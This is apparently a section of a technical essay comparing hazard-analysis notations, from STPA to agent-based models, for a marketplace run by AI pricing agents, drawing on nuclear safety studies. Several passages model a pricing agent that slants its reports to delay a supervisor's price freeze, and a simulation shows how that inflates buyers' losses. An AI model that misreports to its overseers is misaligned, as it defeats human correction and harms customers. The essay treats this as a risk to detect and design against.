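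## Can the notations be combined to cover each other's gaps?

The table shows how the five notations handle the seven test hazards. "Default" means the usual steps lead an analyst to draw the hazard. "Add" names something the analyst has to think of first. "No" means the notation can't express how the hazard works, although the analyst could still write the hazard's name in a box.

| Test hazard | Fault tree | Bow-tie | STPA control structure | Causal influence diagram | Agent-based model |
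|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single error | Default | Default | Default | Add: a node for slips | Add: an error rate |
| Shared error | Add: one event under both sellers | Add: the base model as a common weakness | Add: the base model's developer | Add: one node for both misreadings | Add: a joint error rate |
| Late correction | Add: a time limit | Add: a time limit | Default | Add: the supervisor's decision | Add: a checking schedule |
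| Price spiral | No | No | Add: the marketplace operator | Add: a node for every price change | Default |
| Sustained high prices | No | No | No | Add: future profits | Add: agents that learn |
| Influence on the supervisor | Add: a misleading report | Add: the independence rule | Default | Default | Add: an option to slant reports |
| Gradual loosening | Add: a tree for each date | Add: a diagram for each date | Add: a manager who grants exemptions | Add: a workload node for each month | Add: a rule for exemptions |

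Analysts must start the fault tree and the bow-tie from one seller's price to find the single error, and they must include both sellers in the simulation to find the price spiral.

Only the control structure shows late correction by default, and only the agent-based model shows the price spiral by default. Three notations can't express why high prices last, and the other two can do so only with extra work from the analyst. None of the five shows the shared error or gradual loosening by default, so a team could use them all and still miss both.

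Finding the shared error, the price spiral and sustained high prices also depends on where the analyst draws the model's boundary. If seller A models only its own firm, none of the five notations will show how these hazards work, so adding a notation doesn't help. The other four hazards arise within one firm, so seller A could find them without modelling other firms.

### Putting unsafe commands into a fault tree

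The best-documented combination is HAZCADS (Hazards and Consequences Analysis for Digital Systems). Sandia National Laboratories developed it in research for EPRI, after their review of methods for digital controls in nuclear plants found that none was sufficient alone. Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, set out six steps:

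1. Gather the design documents and information about hazards.
2. Draw an STPA control structure.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions.
4. Draw ordinary fault trees for the system.
5. Insert the unsafe control actions into the trees as events.
6. Sort the resulting cut sets by whether they contain equipment failures, unsafe control actions or both.

STPA adds events that a list of broken parts would leave out. For example, a controller may shut a reactor down whenever the pressure passes a limit, although operators expect the pressure to pass it during start-up. The plant then can't start, even though every part works. The fault tree adds the logic of backups, so analysts can see which unsafe commands can cause the loss on their own and which can do so only in combination.

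Williams and Clark tried the method on an imaginary but realistic system that feeds water to two steam generators. The ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets and the combined tree had 256. Of those 256, 36 contained only equipment failures, 120 mixed failures with unsafe commands, and 100 contained only unsafe commands.

The 220 new cut sets probably come from about 20 new events that STPA found, so the sevenfold increase overstates STPA's contribution. The loss occurs only if both generators lose their water. If each generator had six equipment failures that could stop its water, there would be 6 × 6 = 36 combinations. Adding ten unsafe commands for each generator would give 16 × 16 = 256, of which 120 would pair a failure with a command and 100 would contain only commands. The published figures match these exactly.

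More usefully, eight of the system's 18 digital components appeared in no cut set, so security staff could concentrate on the other ten, at least for this loss.

Williams and Clark also analysed a small laboratory water circuit, in which a tank drains only if the pump stops and a valve is open. In the ordinary tree, this required two separate failures. In the combined tree, 18 cut sets consisted entirely of commands from one device, either the operator's computer or a network switch, so a single device could defeat both protections, which had looked independent. The shared error in the market has the same form, but to find it this way the analyst would have to include the base model's developer in the control structure.

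### Ranking the unsafe commands

A fault tree can help to supply the ranking that STPA lacks. Clark, James and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Joint Cyber/Safety Risk in Nuclear Power Systems*, applied HAZCADS to the emergency cooling of a generic reactor. They assumed that a cyberattack had succeeded, so they gave the unsafe commands a probability of one, then calculated how much more often the reactor core would suffer damage:

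| System receiving unsafe commands | Increase after a small coolant leak | Increase after a general disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic depressurisation | 43 times | About 2,100 times |
| High-pressure injection | About 4 times | About 145 times |
| Heat removal, loop A | About 760 times | About 430 times |
| Heat removal, loop B | About 1,650 times | About 770 times |

Heat removal matters most after a leak, and depressurisation matters most after a general disturbance, such as an unintended shutdown. A designer could not have learned this from a list of unsafe commands. However, the figures measure how much the plant depends on each system, not how likely a wrong command is.

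The analysis also shows the drawbacks of combining the notations. Clark and colleagues left out timing because nuclear risk assessments normally do, although their STPA tables include commands that come too early or too late. They found it hard to fit signals between systems into existing fault trees, so they drew up a separate table of dependencies. They also ran into computing problems. The appendix of commands they modelled takes up 32 pages, and the appendix of those they didn't model takes up 132. They conclude that the work requires expert knowledge of both the method and the plant.

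HAZCADS also leaves out STPA's fourth step, in which analysts work out why an unsafe command might occur. Clark and Williams (2019) explain in their slides, *HAZCADS*, that this step can take a lot of effort and that EPRI moved it to separate methods. In the market, "the supervisor freezes prices too late" would be one event in the tree, whether the cause was a daily report or the sales director's approval procedure. The firm would know that the delay mattered but not which of the two to change. Leveson gives a more serious example from the Texas City refinery, where operators had inadequate procedures and a control board that didn't give them accurate information. A tree that recorded only the operators' wrong commands would omit both causes.

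On a slide headed "Sales Pitch", Clark and Williams report that HAZCADS has always uncovered the root cause, along with many other possible failures, when they applied it to plant systems with known problems. This is encouraging, but they don't say in the slides whether the analysts knew the cause beforehand. A longer list of possible failures is also more likely to include the actual cause. A fairer test would compare HAZCADS with STPA alone, used by another team for the same number of hours.

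Later researchers changed the STPA half. *A Redundancy-Guided Approach for the Hazard Analysis of Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2020) says there is no clear way to draw a control structure for a system with several layers of backup, so it proposes including those layers from the start. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (2021) develops this into a control structure with a level for each layer of backup, and links the resulting fault tree to an event tree. An analyst who drew the two sellers as backups for each other would have more reason to ask what they share.

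### Comparing ways to control a group of robots

*STPA and Bowtie risk analysis study for centralized and hierarchical control architectures* (2020) combines STPA with bow-ties to study groups of mobile robots that work together near people in industrial areas. The researchers used STPA to find detailed risk scenarios for different ways of coordinating the robots. They then used bow-ties to evaluate the scenarios and classify the risks, to help a designer choose an architecture.

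Seller A's marketplace poses a similar choice between relying on a supervisor at each firm and adding one marketplace operator who can suspend any offer. A bow-tie would show the operator as an extra barrier on many paths. If the operator was overworked, all of those paths would lose that barrier. The bow-tie contains no likelihoods unless analysts supply them, so any ranking would depend partly on their judgement.

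*A Comparative Study of STPA Hierarchical Structures in Risk Analysis* used the methods in the opposite order, classifying centralised, hierarchical and modified hierarchical architectures with bow-ties before applying STPA. The 2020 order, with STPA first, seems better for discovering hazards, because analysts can't classify a scenario they haven't found.

A bow-tie doesn't show how a situation develops over time. In *Collision hazard Modeling and Analysis in a multi-mobile robots system transportation task*, Bensaci, Zennir and colleagues instead paired STPA with stochastic Petri nets, in which tokens move between states after random delays. These nets can represent how long a robot or supervisor takes to respond.

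### A chain of three models

None of these combinations includes an influence diagram, but seller A could use one between a control structure and a simulation.

Suppose a firm's team has drawn a control structure in which the supervisor's only feedback is the agent's daily report. The firm could give the supervisor a direct price feed or, more cheaply, have the agent report every hour.

The team then draws an influence diagram to see who gains while the direct feed is missing. The agent may gain by discouraging a price freeze, as before, and the sales director may gain too. If the director decides whether to buy the feed and receives a bonus for sales, the diagram shows a path from that decision through price freezes and sales to the bonus.

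The diagram gives the team a reason to reject hourly reports from the agent, because the agent could slant them as easily as daily ones. It also suggests that someone other than the sales director should decide about the feed.

To estimate how fast the harm grows, the team runs a simple simulation. The normal price is $50, ten people buy each hour, and the agents' pricing rules raise the price by 2% an hour. After n hours, the price is 50 × 1.02ⁿ. The team adds up everything that buyers pay above $50 before the supervisor freezes the price:

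| What the supervisor receives | Hours before the freeze | Price by then | Total overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct alert when the price is 10% too high | 5 | $55 | About $150 |
| An honest daily report | 24 | $80 | About $3,500 |
| One slanted report, then an honest one | 48 | $129 | About $16,500 |
| Two slanted reports, then an honest one | 72 | $208 | About $44,600 |

One slanted report doubles the delay but makes the harm nearly five times as large. The later figures are probably too high, since some buyers would leave as the price rose. A fuller agent-based model would let them switch to seller B, but that wouldn't help them much if seller B's price was rising too.

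### What each translation loses

When the team turned the control structure into an influence diagram, they lost the information about authority. The control structure shows that the supervisor is allowed to give the agent orders, but the influence diagram could look the same if the supervisor could only give advice. The team also had to unroll the control loop into a sequence.

The team's simulation is less general than the influence diagram it was built from. An incentive test on the diagram can rule out a motive whatever the numbers are, but the simulation's results hold only for the numbers the team tried. The simulation also replaces the motive with a rule that somebody wrote, such as "slant one report", so it can show what slanting a report would cost buyers, but not whether the agent would do it.

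To put the result into a fault tree, the team would have to cut the loop between the sellers' prices and replace a delay of any length with an event that either happens or doesn't. If the event is "the supervisor responds after 24 hours or more", responses after five hours and after 23 hours both count as successes. In the simulation, buyers overpay about 20 times as much when the response takes 23 hours as when it takes five.

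Unsafe control actions can also conflict with each other. For example, a supervisor may cause harm by freezing a price or by failing to freeze it. If an analyst enters these in a fault tree as unrelated events, a cut set could require the supervisor to do both at once. The analyst has to remove such combinations, or the tree will contain accidents that can't happen.

Translating a model into another notation can also reveal what the first model left out. The team could draw the control structure without knowing about the sales director's bonus, but it had to ask about rewards to draw the influence diagram. It could then add the director to the control structure as a controller who decides what the supervisor can see.

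### The case for a single method

Koivisto (2025), in *Application of STPA in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, tested whether STPA would add much to an existing analysis by applying it to a backup cooling system for spent fuel at Finland's Loviisa nuclear plant. The plant already had a fault tree based on an FMEA with 40 failure modes and a separate analysis that identified four operator errors.

Koivisto found all of these with STPA, and his descriptions of the operator errors were more detailed. This supports Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds what the older methods find, though only for one system whose earlier analysis was available for comparison. But he concluded that STPA offered little benefit for the extra time it took. It produced many scenarios even for this simple system and gave him no way to rank them. He thought FMEA was probably more effective for finding single component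 failures.

The cooling system has no automatic control. People operate its valves and start its pump by hand, so STPA might have added more to an analysis of two pricing agents. Still, the result shows that a second method may mostly repeat the first. The experts Koivisto consulted thought the control diagram was the most useful part of STPA, because it combined information from many documents and gave specialists something to discuss. A firm could get that benefit without carrying out all four STPA steps.

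A combined analysis can also make people too confident. If seller A's team builds all three models in the chain with only its own firm inside the boundary, it may conclude from each of them that a direct price feed solves the problem. This agreement is not evidence about the price spiral, because none of the models contains seller B's pricing rule. The models also aren't independent, since the same team built each one from the one before. A second team using the same method might catch more of the first team's mistakes, because pooling several analysts' results improved validity in earlier studies.

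How far to trust a combined method already matters in nuclear regulation. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), an industry draft, proposes that companies use results from HAZCADS and a companion method as evidence that they have dealt with common-cause failures. It calls HAZCADS effective at identifying the most likely and credible of these failures. Rebstock's *Hazard Analysis* (2022), a report for the US nuclear regulator, is more cautious. It describes modern hazard analysis as a formal way to generate questions, with no guarantee that the questions are complete or the answers correct.

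If the questions matter most, a team can borrow them without adopting every notation. An STPA team could ask what the two agents have in common, who gains from each missing piece of feedback, and whether each round of price changes makes the next one larger. The last question would reveal the price spiral only if the team knew both sellers' pricing rules, and seller A normally knows only its own.
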